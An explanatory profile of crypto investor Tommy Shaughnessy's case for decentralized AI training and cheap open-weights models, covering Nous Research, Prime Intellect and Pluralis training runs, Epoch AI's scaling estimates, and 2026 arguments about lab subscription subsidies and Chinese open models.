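# Tommy Shaughnessy's views on decentralized AI training and open-weights models

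## Who Shaughnessy is and his first case for open AI, 2024

Tommy (Tom) Shaughnessy is a crypto investor and podcast host. Blockworks' profile page, *Tommy Shaughnessy*, lists him as co-founder of the research firm Delphi Digital and founding partner of its investment arm, Delphi Ventures. He started in stock research at the bank Oppenheimer, on a team covering cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, then founded 51percent Crypto Research and merged it into Delphi, according to KANDO's directory entry, *Mr Tom Shaughnessy*. Delphi Digital opened in 2018, selling research to crypto funds. Since 2019 Delphi Ventures has invested the group's own money, with no outside investors. Shaughnessy interviews founders and investors on The Delphi Podcast. On another podcast, Limitless, his co-founder Anil Lulla credited him with being "early to the AI trend" inside the firm.

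Since early 2024, Shaughnessy has argued that AI should be built on models anyone can download and alter, and that a handful of companies should not control it. At first he wanted the public to build these models together on pooled computers and earn crypto tokens for contributing. By 2026 he was writing more about how cheaply people could run open models that others had trained.

### Weights, training and tokens

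A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine which word the model produces next. Anyone who has the file can run the model and modify it. To train a model, a program repeatedly feeds it text, measures how wrong its predictions are and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic), which must keep exchanging their corrections, so companies usually put them side by side in one building. Each inference request is a small, separate job that one machine or a small group can handle without communicating with the rest.

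Anyone can download the weights of an open-weights model, while a closed model's weights stay with its developer and customers reach it through an app or a paid interface. Nous Research, an AI group important to Shaughnessy's story, released an open-weights model called Hermes 3 in 2024. It was made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, which means training the existing model a little further on new material. Willison (2024), a software developer, showed readers how to try the 8-billion-weight version, a 4.58-gigabyte download. That is under five bits per weight, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

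Strictly speaking, open source also requires releasing the code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model. Shaughnessy, like much of the industry, often says "open source" when he means open weights, which obscures users' dependence on the company that makes and releases the model. Alexander Long, who founded the decentralized-training company Pluralis Research, argued in a post quoted by his investor USV that the defining properties of open source, such as anyone's ability to take part, "do not exist at the foundation model layer". (A foundation model is a large general model that others are built from.) A programmer can send a correction to Linux, for example, but nobody outside Meta can help make the next Llama or oblige Meta to publish it.

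Crypto investors think they have a way around this, modeled on Bitcoin. Bitcoin pays strangers to run computers by giving newly created bitcoin to whoever adds a block of transactions to the ledger. The prospect of payment has led people to fill warehouses with machines, though no central company hired them. A crypto token for an AI network would work the same way. The network issues tradable tokens, gives some to each person who supplies a GPU, and charges customers in those tokens. If customers come, their demand should raise the token's price, so early suppliers may accept tokens instead of cash. In principle, the network can gather hardware before it has any revenue. The crypto industry is quite confident about this, and Blockworks' *How crypto can solve AI's centralization problem* describes crypto as "very good at one thing: getting humans to do one thing".

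Karan Malhotra, a co-founder of Nous, gave the same reasoning to the journalist Leo Schwartz. Schwartz (2025) reported in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* that Malhotra wanted people to lend idle computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction". Malhotra also saw crypto as a defense against strangers who join a training run and send back junk or deliberately spoil the model. The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker here, because anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's answer almost instantly, while checking that a distant GPU did its share of a training run honestly can take a large part of the work itself. Blockchains can keep a ledger consistent when some participants lie, but the ledger may still record a bad contribution. Schwartz wrote that it was unclear whether Nous could fully prevent such poisoning and stay as efficient as a single data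 center.

### "Crypto x AI Is Inevitable"

Shaughnessy brought these ideas together in the Delphi Digital essay *Crypto x AI Is Inevitable*. The firm's copy has no byline or date, but a translated repost lists "Tommy" of Delphi as the author and Shaughnessy's Twitter account as the source. In that version, he writes that Nous had "just today" announced a project on Bittensor, a crypto network that pays for AI work. ChainCatcher's news item on the Nous project (2024) is dated 30 January, so the essay dates from about the end of that month.

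Shaughnessy began by arguing that because a few companies make the models everybody else builds on, one company's decision can have wide effects. He asked readers to picture OpenAI adjusting a model slightly and the change affecting millions of customized ChatGPTs. He also imagined an AI jury that doubles a defendant's prison term because of skin color or an unusually spelled name. In his view, no board is free of bias, however ethical its members. He called centralized AI "an inevitability" and expected Google and Apple to offer personal assistants tied to people's accounts and devices, but he asked for an alternative.

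Under that alternative, people would contribute money, data or time on their GPUs and would "own part of the final model". He suggested that a network could pay people who agreed to hand over their data. At the time, The New York Times was suing OpenAI over the use of its articles. He also said that public auditing would make open models safer, and that legal and ethical worries would slow centralized companies more than open networks.

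Shaughnessy also forecast "billions of AI models", though in another passage he said millions. As evidence, he cited more than 490,000 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 3 million custom ChatGPTs in OpenAI's store. A person might download a model and adapt it for private use, or a company might build one for a single task, such as managing funds on a crypto exchange. He thought a service that could choose the right model for each request would then be very valuable, and he invited anyone building such a service to message him.

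The counts support a somewhat different conclusion. A custom ChatGPT is a set of instructions and files added to OpenAI's model, so all 3 million depend on one company, which is the situation he had set out to criticize. Many of the models on Hugging Face are likewise variants of a few originals. Both figures fit a world with many adaptations but few base models, whose makers keep much of the power. His colleagues Saunders and Macedo separately argued that competition would produce "millions of models" and that crypto suited such a world. Their argument has the same problem, unless someone finds a way to spread the making of base models too.

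Shaughnessy's answer was to use idle hardware. He wrote that research over the previous ten years had gone into making giant data centers more efficient, and he expected technology over the next ten to draw on "latent GPU and user hardware at scale". Nvidia could not ship enough H100s, then its leading AI chip, and large technology companies had a hold over the supply. Mac Pros and other privately owned machines could help fill the gap. He named io.net, Akash and Gensyn as leaders. All three try to pool scattered GPUs.

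He treated training and inference together here, but they have different requirements. A home computer can answer requests to a small model by itself, but to help train a large one it must exchange updates with many other machines over a home internet connection. Nous's method worked with consumer GPUs, but Schwartz reported that the company would at first admit only people with access to data centers. Crypto's largest existing stock of machines could not be repurposed either, because chips made for Bitcoin mining cannot run AI models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* describes Bitcoin miners moving into AI, where they contribute electricity and buildings.

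### What Delphi owned

Delphi had money in several companies that this argument favored, and Shaughnessy listed them at the end of the essay. They include io.net, one of his three "leaders", and Inference Labs, TestMachine and Upshot, which he had used as examples of better applications. The list also includes 0G Labs, which works on data storage for AI on blockchains; a company issuing a token tied to Bittensor; and an indirect holding in Stability AI, which develops image models. DefiLlama's *Crypto Investments by Delphi Digital* lists Delphi as an investor in a $30 million round for io.net on 5 March 2024 and a $35 million round for 0G on 26 March.

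Nous is not on the essay's list, but Delphi Ventures was an early backer. Schwartz names Delphi among the investors in Nous's seed rounds, which raised about $20 million in total. CypherHunter does not list Delphi in Nous's $5.2 million seed round of January 2024, so Delphi probably invested later. Delphi has also invested twice in Ambient, a blockchain project built around AI, including in the $7.2 million seed round reported in CoinDesk's *AI-Infused Blockchain Ambient to 'Replace Bitcoin,' Says Co-Founder* (2025).

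There is no comparable evidence that Delphi or Shaughnessy invested in Prime Intellect, another company that set out to train models on scattered computers. Prime Intellect's seed announcement of April 2024 doesn't mention either of them, and neither does CypherHunter's longer list of that round's investors, ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing*, or the post in which Intel Capital announced its part in a $130 million round in 2026. DefiLlama's list of Delphi's deals also omits Prime Intellect, but it omits Nous too, so the omission proves little and a stake remains possible.

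### Who would pay the owners?

Shaughnessy saw a commercial weakness in his own proposal. Tokens, he wrote, were attracting "supply side users (and speculators)", while developers who used companies like OpenAI had "a lock on the demand side". He left it as an interesting open question whether crypto projects could find customers, and it is arguably the main one. A network can pay its suppliers out of what customers spend or in newly issued tokens, which dilute existing holders. Without customers, it can pay only in new tokens, and the suppliers' pay then depends on finding buyers for them.

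Shaughnessy also did not explain how the owners of an open model would earn income from it. He wanted models that people could download and personalize, and he wanted contributors to own them. But anyone can download an open model and run it without paying its owners. The owners might sell access to a hosted copy, but a rival could do the same without having any training costs to recover. They could keep the weights private and charge for them, but that would give up the openness that was the point of the exercise.

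In April 2024, Prime Intellect (2024) told investors and the public that its platform would enable "co-ownership of AI models by contributing compute, code, data, capital, or expertise". By July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) described a cloud platform for customizing open models. Customers for such a service are easier to identify than buyers of a share in a free model.

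Shaughnessy was also frank about recruitment, conceding that crypto was "so-so in the minds of Web2 builders" (engineers at conventional internet companies). He thought it was easier to learn crypto than to learn how to build a foundation model. Fear of scams contributed to crypto's reputation. Two months earlier, Breitman (2023) had warned in *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party* that "crypto hustlers" were attaching themselves to AI, hoping to take money from unsuspecting people. Malhotra told Schwartz that AI researchers were skeptical because crypto left "a lot of room for grift", and that Nous's own founders had hesitated before adding a blockchain.

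Nous is also the best evidence for Shaughnessy's prediction that a project able to attract AI talent would have a significant advantage. Its founders were AI researchers, and in April 2025 the crypto venture firm Paradigm supplied almost all of a $50 million round that valued Nous's tokens at $1 billion. Nous had not yet decided whether to issue a token, so the valuation reflects what one investor expected and is a poor measure of demand from people who wanted to use a model.

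Doubts about the wider field came from both inside and outside Delphi. Delphi Digital's *DeAI Compressed*, a colleague's summary of the firm's thinking on decentralized AI, concedes that the cost of building foundation models gives Big Tech "a pronounced advantage". On Limitless, Jose Macedo, another Delphi co-founder, said the firm had an edge in crypto AI but was still "paying tuition" in AI generally. Outside the firm, *AI-Based Crypto Tokens: The Illusion of Decentralized AI?* (Mafrur, 2025) reviewed leading projects to see how much they offered beyond ordinary centralized services.

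### The Nous interview and the May 2024 post

Two months after the essay, in *Nous Research*, Shaughnessy (2024) interviewed a guest from the group, introduced as Jeff, about the Bittensor project the essay had mentioned. Bittensor consists of separate markets, called subnets, that each pay crypto tokens for a different kind of AI work. The Nous subnet paid people to fine-tune language models. Taostats' *Subnet 6 (zeta)* explains that another subnet supplied new synthetic text every day as training and test material. This mattered because ordinary benchmarks use fixed public questions, and a developer can train a model on those until its score means very little.

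This came closer to a working version of Shaughnessy's idea than anything in the essay. Strangers improved open models, a public contest ranked the results, and the winners earned tokens. But the contest scored models on text from GPT-4 and, according to the episode's published description, Delphi Ventures' *Nous Research* (2024), from Anthropic's Claude. The aim was to approximate the best models, so contestants earned tokens by imitating closed systems, with no evident reward for surpassing them. Fine-tuning also depended on finished weights that a company such as Meta had already paid for.

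In a May 2024 post, Shaughnessy said he preferred community ownership to "a centralized black box". A community could improve somebody else's model by fine-tuning it, but to own a model from the beginning, it would have to train the base model itself, on machines in many places. Later that year, Nous, with its DisTrO method, and Prime Intellect, with INTELLECT-1, both set out to make this possible.

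## Can pooled computers compete with frontier labs? The evidence of 2024 and 2025

On 31 October 2024, Shaughnessy posted that the consensus was that AI labs would beat crypto AI projects. He named Nous Research and Prime Intellect as evidence against it. Nous, which Delphi has backed, had published a preliminary report two months earlier on DisTrO, a method for training over slow connections. Prime Intellect was then halfway through a six-week run to train a model called INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents.

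By then, the two companies could show that people can train a language model over the internet. They could not yet show that such a model can match the best ones from frontier labs (the companies, such as OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable models), or that training this way saves money. Shaughnessy's post claimed that such training is possible and, by setting the two companies against the labs, suggested that the resulting models could match the labs' best. The claim about saving money goes back to his January essay, in which he expected idle GPUs to help make up for the shortage of new ones.

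### Why distance slows training

The usual way to train on many GPUs is to give each one, or each small group, its own copy of the model. Each GPU or group processes different text and computes a correction to the model's weights. The machines then average their corrections and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical. A long run repeats this tens of thousands of times.

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights. A correction contains one number for each weight, so at 32 bits per number it comes to 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, and takes 320 seconds to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says the machines took 38 minutes to compute 100 steps, or about 23 seconds per step. With a full exchange after every step, the GPUs would have spent more than 90% of their time waiting.

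Rounding each number to 8 bits shrinks the correction to 10 gigabytes and the transfer to 80 seconds. If the machines also exchange corrections only once every 100 steps, the delay averages 0.8 seconds per step, a 400-fold saving. (Averaging among many machines takes more traffic than a single transfer, but the saving is still 400-fold.) Savings on this scale are essential. In an extreme case from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years with the ordinary method and typical home upload speeds.

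### DisTrO and DeMo: smaller updates

Nous concentrated on making each update smaller because it worried that Meta might stop releasing Llama. In *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), Quesnelle called this "an actual existential threat". Nous lacked the 20,000 H100s it would need to build a replacement, but it had a community willing to lend GPUs.

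For the first test, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, trained a model of 1.2 billion weights twice on 32 H100s, once with the standard method and once with DisTrO. With DisTrO, each GPU received 86.8 megabytes per step instead of 74.4 gigabytes, 857 times less. The DisTrO model finished with a slightly lower prediction error and did better on five of six benchmarks, but took 19.8 hours to train instead of 17.1. The team calculated that a home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 7 seconds to download each step's data, more than twice as long as the H100s took for a whole step. They did not yet know why DisTrO worked so well or whether the reduction in data would hold for larger models.

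Willison (2024) wrote that if DisTrO worked as advertised, it could enable SETI@home-style projects in which thousands of home users contribute their GPUs. That November, Nous explained more of the technique by publishing DeMo, the earlier algorithm on which DisTrO builds, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines distributed across the internet*.

In DeMo, each machine keeps a running total of its recent corrections, in which older ones gradually fade. The machine divides this total into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image files also use, to rewrite each block as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns. It sends only the few strongest patterns. The rest stay in the running total and can build up until they are strong enough to send.

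Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, tested this on 64 H100s with models of roughly 300 million and 1 billion weights. For the larger model, sending the 16 strongest patterns per block cut traffic from 2,417 to 55 megabytes per step, and the model scored slightly above the standard version on all three benchmarks. Sending only one pattern per block cut traffic about 700-fold, with a small drop on one benchmark. These are good controlled comparisons because each model had a conventionally trained counterpart, but the models were tiny by 2024 standards.

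### DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1: fewer exchanges

Prime Intellect got most of its saving by having machines exchange updates less often. The method, DiLoCo, came from Google DeepMind, one of the labs that crypto projects were supposed to challenge. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains alone on its own text for many steps, after which site i has weights θᵢ. The k sites then compute the average difference, Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ). They use Δ to update θ, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and all start again from the new θ.

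The risk is that the sites' models diverge while they train separately, so that the averaged model is worse than any one of them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found little sign of this with eight sites and models of 60 to 400 million weights. In their main experiment, the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps and the resulting model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computing and data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

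INTELLECT-1 was 25 times larger than the largest model in those tests. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) between 10 October and 22 November 2024, using up to 112 H100 GPUs in up to eight data centers. Thirty contributors supplied the hardware. The sites exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps, which gives the 400-fold saving calculated above. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when some were in Europe and Asia. The GPUs therefore spent 96% of their time computing in the American setup and 83% in the global one. When four of twelve machines dropped out at once, the team had to resume from an earlier saved copy.

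The resulting model was respectable for its size but well behind the leaders. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, it scored 37.5%. Meta's first 7-billion-weight LLaMA, trained on a similar amount of text, scored 35.1%, and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, trained on twice as much, scored 54.8%. Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with other groups' models, which differ in their data as well as their training method, so these scores don't measure the effect of DiLoCo alone. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of computing, which suggests that DiLoCo reduced performance only modestly.

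The difference in scale was much larger. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, and *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) reports that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens using 16,000 H100s. A common estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that estimate, the Llama 3 model took about 600 times as much arithmetic as INTELLECT-1. The run Shaughnessy cited was good evidence that the technique works, but it was far too small to settle whether crypto projects could beat the labs.

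### Niche models and reinforcement learning

In a February 2025 interview with the crypto media company Bankless, Shaughnessy contrasted a few frontier models with many niche ones. Pooled computers can compete more easily on niche models, because a model for a single task can be small and doesn't have to beat OpenAI's best model at everything.

By that spring he was less sure about the niche models. In The Delphi Podcast's *Sam Lehman*, he told his guest, an investor at Symbolic Capital, that he had long expected the world to split into "millions of fine-tuned models" and a handful of very large ones. He said that building a searchable database of Delphi's past investment work for a large model to consult had moved him somewhat away from fine-tuning. If looking up the right documents can replace customizing a model, people will need fewer niche models and rely more on strong general ones,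 which are the hardest to train on scattered machines.

Most of the conversation was about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Lehman argued that this suits scattered machines. Much of the work is generating practice answers, and each machine can write one without contacting the others. It needs a fairly recent copy of the weights and sends back little more than text.

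Prime Intellect tried this with INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion weights. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report that volunteers' machines wrote the answers and a trusted central cluster updated the weights. Each new version was a 62-gigabyte file that took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers. In each round, their machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the cluster reinforced the answers that scored better than others to the same problem. When all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong, the model could learn nothing from comparing them, so the system discarded them and had the machines write more. The volunteers' machines did about four times as much computing as the central cluster.

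Because delivery was slow, the volunteers were always working with weights at least two rounds old. In a trial with a smaller model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm. Checking the volunteers' work took little computation, unlike checking in ordinary training over the internet. A model writes an answer one token at a time, but a checker can run the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is up to 100 times faster. The checker then compares the model's internal numbers with a fingerprint that the volunteer submitted. The system penalized and expelled machines that sent bad files.

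INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on its base model, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning. The score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and on the 2025 competition from 64.8 to 64.9. The coding score rose by less than two points, and the instruction-following score fell by about the same amount. Jaghouar and colleagues suggested that larger gains would require a better base model or better training problems. Lehman likewise stressed that reinforcement learning needs a strong base model.

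Shaughnessy pressed Lehman on why an open network would do this better than OpenAI. Lehman compared a closed lab to a brilliant child alone in a room with the best tutors, and an open network to a school where talented people share ideas. The analogy is a fair argument for letting many people write practice problems and ways of marking them. It is much less relevant to where the GPUs should be, since a company can collect problems from everyone and still train in one building. Lehman also admitted to wondering whether open projects could really beat the labs' models.

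Shaughnessy was more optimistic. He said Delphi was bullish on open-source crypto AI and that openness and shared ownership "logically should lead to a better outcome". But he also described companies like OpenAI as Goliaths with "clearly better tech right now". He was therefore predicting that open projects would eventually overtake the frontier labs, though he did not say when.

### Which later models came from pooled computers?

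By the end of 2025, the companies Shaughnessy followed had trained several larger or more ambitious models. Only some of these models are evidence for training over the internet, and several started from another company's weights.

| Model | Weights | Where the training took place | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Data centers linked by the internet | New model |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Answers on volunteers' machines, updates on a central cluster | Alibaba's QwQ-32B |
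| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | Central cluster | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Nous's Psyche network, over the internet | New model |
| Hermes 4.3 | 36 billion | Psyche nodes in data centers, linked by the internet | ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base |
| Pluralis's public run | 7.5 billion | Consumer GPUs linked by the internet | New model |

INTELLECT-3 has the most impressive results. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report that the model scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME competition and outscored some open models more than six times its size. But they trained it on up to 512 H200s, a successor to the H100, and Epoch AI confirms that the run was centralized. The practice problems came through Prime Intellect's public Environments Hub, so the company kept the open collaboration that Lehman had praised, but it dropped the scattered hardware. INTELLECT-3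 is a success for open models, but it isn't evidence that pooled computers can compete with the labs.

Hermes 4.3 is better evidence. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training the model twice, once conventionally and once on 24 nodes of Psyche, a network that uses DisTrO to exchange updates and the Solana blockchain to coordinate the machines. The Psyche run matched the speed of central training and produced a model that scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The two runs used different optimizers, so the higher scores may have nothing to do with where the machines were, but the result shows that the method can handle a model of useful size. Both runs covered only post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a model that can already predict text well, and ByteDance had done the much larger job of building that base model.

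Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run ever, then announces a move "from provability to performance". Nous planned to experiment with recipes for future foundation models and, in the meantime, to train Hermes on ByteDance's weights. Using them was a sensible way to get a good model quickly, but it left Nous dependent on another company's willingness to publish its weights, the problem that had led Nous to build DisTrO.

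Pluralis came closest to Shaughnessy's original picture of idle machines in people's homes. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a run on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, some with connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. A home GPU has too little memory to train the whole model, so Pluralis split the layers among machines, which passed intermediate results from one to the next. Without compression, each transfer would take about 5 seconds and a pass through the model about 3 minutes. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be compressed to a hundredth of their size, which cut each transfer to about 0.05 seconds. Machines dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only 10% of their peers. The team let the machines' weights drift apart somewhat instead of stopping to retry.

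The Pluralis design may also give a model's contributors a way to earn money, which Shaughnessy's 2024 essay lacked. Lehman explained that contributors could each keep a piece of the model on their own hardware and collect rewards when people used the model. Users would have to pay the network because nobody could obtain all the weights, but for the same reason the model would not be open-weights.

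### How far behind, and at what cost?

Epoch AI estimated on 29 December 2025 that the largest models pretrained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power used in internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that if both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

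The faster rate probably cannot continue, because the networks would soon need enormous amounts of hardware. The peak speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware would pay for a frontier-scale run by 2025 standards. From such comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

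The top of that range assumes that AI networks can attract hardware with crypto tokens, as Shaughnessy had proposed in 2024. Yet he told Lehman he was encouraged that Nous, Prime Intellect and others were attracting so much interest "without tokens". Interest from researchers and investors is valuable, but it can't replace $30 billion worth of hardware.

The case that decentralized training saves money is the weakest of the three. INTELLECT-1's contributors donated their computing, so we can't infer from that run what a paying customer would spend. Nous says Psyche can "dramatically reduce the cost" of training, but Hermes 4.3 was trained on machines in data centers, and matching the speed of central training doesn't make it cheaper. DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation is that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times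 as much computing as a central one to produce an equally good model.

Very cheap idle hardware could make up for that penalty, at least for groups that can't afford a data center. Epoch AI expects the frontier companies, which can afford them, to keep building data centers because they are more efficient. It expects smaller groups to keep training over the internet and, if they continue to publish their weights, to produce larger open models that trail the frontier.

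## The 2026 argument that cheap open-weights models will undercut closed labs

By 2026, Shaughnessy had rebuilt his case on the possibility that an open model could trail the frontier and still be good enough for most work. In posts from May and June, he granted that closed models would win the hardest tasks, but he expected most usage to go to whatever offered the best combination of price, speed, privacy and quality. In The Delphi Podcast's *OpenAI is Making a MASSIVE Mistake*, from about July 2026, he described a "barbell" in which a small share of customers, such as those inventing medicines or materials, would pay any price for the best model, while everybody else would get intelligence as cheaply as possible.

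In 2024, Shaughnessy wanted the public to train and own AI models. By 2026, companies, most of them Chinese, were training models and giving away the weights, and he saw the opportunity in running those models.

In a post of 2 June 2026, reported in 赵's *AI收费变革、算力成本飙升*, Shaughnessy described what he considered the most obvious way for AI to crash. In his scenario, the labs sell subscriptions for much less than it costs to serve heavy users. Companies that need data protection or compliance approval then move to the API, the metered interface through which software sends requests to a model, and their bills exceed their budgets. Open models can do much of the same work for a thirtieth to a hundredth of the price, so the labs can't charge more without losing customers, and eventually the labs' investors lose patience.

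### How large is the subsidy?

According to the notes for Shaughnessy's interview on Unchained, a crypto podcast, a $200 subscription buys about $8,000 of metered use, a 40-fold subsidy. In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every OpenAI and Anthropic plan and ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits. According to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*, Anthropic's $200 plan allowed about $8,000 of use at API prices, and OpenAI's allowed about $14,000, or 70 times the fee.

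Those figures are maximums that few subscribers reach. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculated that a month of moderately heavy coding would have cost $2,180 at API prices, about 11 times the $200 cost of two subscriptions.

API prices also include a profit. Cuofano (2026), in *The Subsidized AGI Economy*, notes that SemiAnalysis assumed a 75% margin on API sales. On that assumption, $8,000 of use costs Anthropic $2,000 to supply. The true subsidy at full use is then 10-fold, and the company breaks even on a subscriber who uses 10% of the allowance. OpenAI's plan would cost $3,500 to supply at full use and break even at just under 6% of the allowance. Cuofano thinks light users pay for the heavy ones and that subscriptions as a whole probably break even or make a small profit.

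Falling costs may also help the labs. Cuofano estimates that token prices fall about tenfold a year. If costs fell as quickly, OpenAI could supply that $3,500 of computing for $350 a year later and $35 the year after, well below the fee. But Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that usage has so far grown faster than the cost per token has fallen.

### When customers pay by the token

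GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, switched to billing by the token on 1 June, the day before Shaughnessy's post. GitHub's product chief had said in April that the old pricing was unsustainable because a quick question and a programming job lasting hours cost the user the same. One user estimated that a monthly bill of $44.68 would become $754.29, and another, on a $39 plan, expected to pay $847. These estimates came from heavy users who were upset enough to post them, so they are a poor guide to the typical bill.

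Uber is the best-known corporate case. 赵 reports that it used up a year's AI budget in four months. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes Uber's technology chief on having to start over because spending had exceeded the budget. This confirms the overrun but not the four-month figure.

An overrun may also mean that employees found the product more useful than the budget assumed. Willison argued in May that companies' willingness to pay API prices showed that OpenAI and Anthropic had finally found something customers badly want. SemiAnalysis found in conversations with enterprise customers that many technology-minded Fortune 500 companies spent well under $2,000 per employee a year on AI, mostly in engineering and data science. Companies that run coding agents all day do face the pressure Shaughnessy described, but most employers don't yet spend enough on AI to have much reason to switch to cheaper models.

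### A thirtieth of the price?

At Shaughnessy's June prices, a job in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 2 million would cost $14.50 on Kimi K2.7 Code, made by Moonshot AI of Beijing, and $15.96 on GLM 5.1, made by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Cuofano puts models in the class of Anthropic's Opus at roughly $7 to $15 per million tokens, so the same job would cost about $84 to $180, or 5 to 12 times as much.

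Kimi would be a thirtieth of the price only if the job cost $435 on a closed model, or about $36 per million tokens. The most expensive models may come close. On the podcast, Shaughnessy doubted that companies would pay "$25 per million input" for future versions of Fable, Anthropic's top model. At that rate, the input alone would cost $250, 17 times the whole Kimi bill. But customers buy such models for the hardest tasks, which he already concedes to the closed labs. For the ordinary work he expects to move to open models, the saving is closer to tenfold.

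Cheaper tokens may not save money if a model needs several attempts, so tests on whole tasks are more useful than token prices. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey, which ran the same 100 legal tasks on Kimi 2.6 for $84 and on Opus for $954, an 11-fold difference. Kimi fully passed 11% of the tasks as released and 15% after Harvey fine-tuned it, compared with 14% for Opus. The fine-tuned model's lead is a single task, so the result is best treated as a tie at an eleventh of the price. However, both models failed most of the tasks, and a law firm might pay more for a model that passed most of them.

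By July, Shaughnessy was claiming that open-weights models offered 90 or 95% of the intelligence of closed models for "a hundredth or a tenth the cost". The claim of a tenth of the cost is well supported. The intelligence percentage is harder to interpret, because small differences in reliability add up over a long job. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time, another does so 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Over 20 steps, the first succeeds 82% of the time and the second 36%. Customers can accept the cheaper model for short or easily checked work and still need the better one for an agent that runs unattended.

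### Who has switched?

Coinbase, the crypto exchange, divides its work in a similar way. In June 2026 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company had cut AI spending nearly in half while its token use kept growing. Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes him as saying that Coinbase was "experimenting" with GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 as defaults. Engineers could still choose another model, and he recommended frontier models for complex planning. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* nevertheless presented the spending cut as a move to cheap Chinese models.

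Open models accounted for only part of Coinbase's saving. 高's *美国科技企业悄然转向中国AI模型，Coinbase带头用上GLM与Kimi* reports that Coinbase also used software to send each request to the cheapest suitable model, shortened prompts by leaving out irrelevant files, and reused earlier computations instead of paying for them again. In one application, the share of requests that could reuse earlier work rose from 5% to 60%. Armstrong gave no dollar figures and did not separate the effects of these measures, so nobody outside Coinbase can tell how much of the saving came from the models.

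Other companies went further. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek V4 and reported saving millions of dollars. The coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer, on Kimi K2.5. Composer is the kind of niche model that Shaughnessy forecast in 2024.

The broadest figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. 观察者网's *又一美国科技巨头，悄然转向中国大模型* (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of its tokens rose from under 2% to more than 40% in the year to April 2026. Developers who use OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models, and its numbers exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese models' share of spending is also much smaller than their share of tokens because they are cheaper. At a tenth of the price, 40% of the tokens would account for about 6% of the spending.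 Shaughnessy's forecast about usage could therefore come true while the closed labs keep nearly all the revenue.

### Have the labs lost their pricing power?

In June 2026 the cost of the leading American services was rising even as Coinbase and others turned to Chinese models, according to a report in The Information quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* (2026). This suggests that the labs' prices had not hit a ceiling. In July, Shaughnessy pointed to an index of token prices that had fallen 20 or 25% in 30 days. He took this as a sign that people were using cheaper models, which is plausible, but such a shift can lower the average price without forcing any lab to cut its own.

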